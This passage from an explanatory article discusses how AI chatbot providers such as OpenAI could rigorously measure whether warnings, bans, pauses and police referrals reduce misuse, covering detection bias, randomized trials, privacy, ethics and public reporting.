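|---|---|
| Repeat violations | Users disguise their requests or switch to another chatbot |
| Returns under new accounts | Banned users get better at hiding who they are |
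| Acceptance of help | People open the page and close it again |
| Follow-up by police or another receiver | The receiver reports back mainly on cases that went well |

Suppose a provider warns 1,000 users suspected of fraud and leaves 1,000 similar users alone. In the unwarned group, 200 people keep asking the chatbot for help with fraud, and the monitoring software catches them all. In the warned group, 190 keep asking, but 30 of them have learned to disguise their requests, so the software catches only 160. Detected repeat violations are therefore 20% lower in the warned group, while actual misuse is only 5% lower. If the ten people who stopped because of the warning were just curious and would never have cheated anybody, the warning has not reduced the number of victims.

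A change in the detector can also look like a change in user behavior. OpenAI estimated that its new tool for finding child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while catching about as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. The drop would reflect far fewer false positives. But if a company switched to such a tool halfway through a before-and-after study of warnings, flags would fall by almost half even if users behaved exactly as before. The company should use one version of the detector throughout, or run the same version over all the data at the end.

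A provider could measure repeat violations better by having reviewers read a random sample of later conversations from both groups, including ones the software had not flagged, without knowing which response each user had received. The reviewers would catch some of the disguised requests, but they would also have to read more private chats. They would need to keep checking for months, since the warnings on Twitter had no detectable effect after four weeks.

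A provider can usefully compare two messages by how many people accept help after seeing each one, because people can't benefit from a service they never contact. The comparison would be more convincing if the service confirmed, without giving names, how many people from each group had a real conversation with a counselor and how many came back.

For referrals, the company could ask the receiver a few fixed questions after 30 days and again after six months: whether an officer reached the person, whether the officer thought the threat was real, whether the police already knew about it, and what they did. The company would then know whether referrals arrive and how often they are right, but not whether a referral prevented an attack, because an officer who finds a gun and a written plan still can't know what the person would have done. Arrests are also a poor measure, as they were in Chicago.

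### Following people beyond the service

A company that bans someone usually can't see what they do next, so other organizations hold the most important data. In November 2026 OpenAI joined Lantern, a program run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, in which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. Newsroom America describes Lantern as a way to act on abuse across platforms, not as a research project, but a similar exchange could help show whether bans stop misuse or move it elsewhere.

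For example, a provider might randomly assign 2,000 borderline accounts to a ban or to restricted access. It would send coded versions of the users' email addresses and phone numbers to an independent research center, and rival companies would send coded lists of accounts they had caught misusing their own services. The center would report only totals, such as 300 banned users and 150 restricted users caught misusing a rival's service, so no company would learn who they were.

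This would miss people who used a new email address and phone number, and banned users have more reason to do that. It also creates a privacy risk, even if everyone follows the rules. Codes made from phone numbers are often easy to reverse, because a computer can try every possible number. A leak would reveal that an AI company had once flagged a named person, and most of those people may have done nothing wrong.

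Linking users to police or death records would come closer to measuring harm, but it would be more intrusive. In the trial of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, researchers would need to identify about 960,000 people and check their records to count the 72 harms. The police might also want the list for other purposes, as happened with Chicago's scores. If providers ever link such records, an independent body should hold them, delete the identifying details after matching, and have legal protection against demands to use them in investigations. For most questions about warnings and pauses, what researchers would learn probably wouldn't justify the intrusion.

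### Which cases should never go without a response?

A provider should not withhold a response from some users, even to run a trial. They include people who make a credible threat against someone, people who seem to be in immediate danger of suicide, and anyone whose conduct the law requires the provider to report. The provider can still learn from these cases by comparing two good responses. It might randomize the wording of a crisis message, or whether staff follow up a police referral with a phone call the next day.

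In milder cases, withholding the response from one group can be ethical if nobody knows whether it helps. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this is harder on social media, where leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harmful posts, and malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. A private chatbot conversation usually has no audience, but a user may intend to harm someone else, so the company has to consider people outside the trial.

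Users usually can't consent to a specific test, because knowing that a company is testing its warnings may change how they react. An ethics board should therefore decide whether the extra risk is small enough to run the test without that consent. Randomizing the length of a pause is easier to defend than randomizing who gets a police visit. The company can say publicly that it tests its safety responses, and still let anyone appeal.

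Before starting, the company should also set rules for stopping early. A small outside committee could review the results at fixed times and end the trial if one group was clearly suffering more harm. The committee needs strong evidence to declare early success, because each review adds another chance of a false positive. If analysts test the results five times at the usual 5% threshold and stop at the first significant one, a response with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to make a difference. The committee can reasonably accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm.

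Pre-registration lets outsiders check the result. The company publishes its main outcome, sample size and method before it has any data, so that it can't later choose whichever of ten measures looks best. It then has to publish null results too. If it tested 40 useless responses, about one would look significantly beneficial by chance, and readers who saw only that trial would be misled. A null result can also save other companies from relying on a response that doesn't work. The Nextdoor trials and the Facebook result on hidden comments are good examples.

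Staff who designed a response, or whose managers have praised it in public, should not be the only people to judge it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a possible model for outside review. OpenAI has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The agreements cover on-site work in a secure space, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Researchers who studied flagged accounts would need similar terms, and working on site would let them analyze sensitive conversations without taking copies away. The current agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays, so a contract for trials should state that the company cannot suppress an unwelcome result.

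### What has OpenAI promised to report?

OpenAI announced its Community Safety Report on October 30, 2026. According to Rijo, the first edition will cover July to December 2026, and OpenAI plans an update every six months. OpenAI promises that the report will cover violence prevention, other community safety issues and "the effectiveness of our safeguards". The report will also describe how OpenAI trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to these problems, and include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data".

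OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which data it would share. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of referrals in each country or the error rate of its age prediction. It said it would share "meaningful findings", which, as Rijo notes, leaves OpenAI to decide what is meaningful. OpenAI could meet that promise with more activity counts, but these would add little to what it already publishes.

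To support a claim about effectiveness, the report would need to contain at least:

- the number of cases at each step, from flag to review to response, and how long each step took
- what happened to users after each response over a fixed period, including how many left
- a comparison group for every claim that a safeguard reduced something, with the margin of error
- any changes to the detectors or rules during the period
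- the results of tests in which a safeguard made no difference or did harm

In a hypothetical test, OpenAI randomly assigns 3,000 first-time violators to receive either a warning or a warning and a pause. Within 90 days, 20% of the first group and 16% of the second break the same rule again, and the margin of error puts the true difference between about 1 and 7 percentage points. Publishing a result like this would let readers judge whether the pause's benefit was worth the inconvenience to people flagged by mistake. The safety summary scores OpenAI published in May could not support that kind of judgment because they came from simulated conversations.

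The first edition can't contain much of this about the newest safeguards. OpenAI announced only at the end of October that it would end chats and pause accounts, so the edition will cover at most about two months of their use, which is too short for a 90-day follow-up. OpenAI could still publish the earlier rates of repeat violations and register a plan for testing the new measures, so that readers can check the second edition against that plan.

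OpenAI should already be able to say more about its referrals. For the 200 or so it made between July and September, it could ask each agency whether officers reached the person and whether they thought the threat was real, then publish the totals, including how many agencies never replied. The two cases it has cited so far both led to arrests, so they don't show how often a referral reached nobody or frightened someone who was writing a story.
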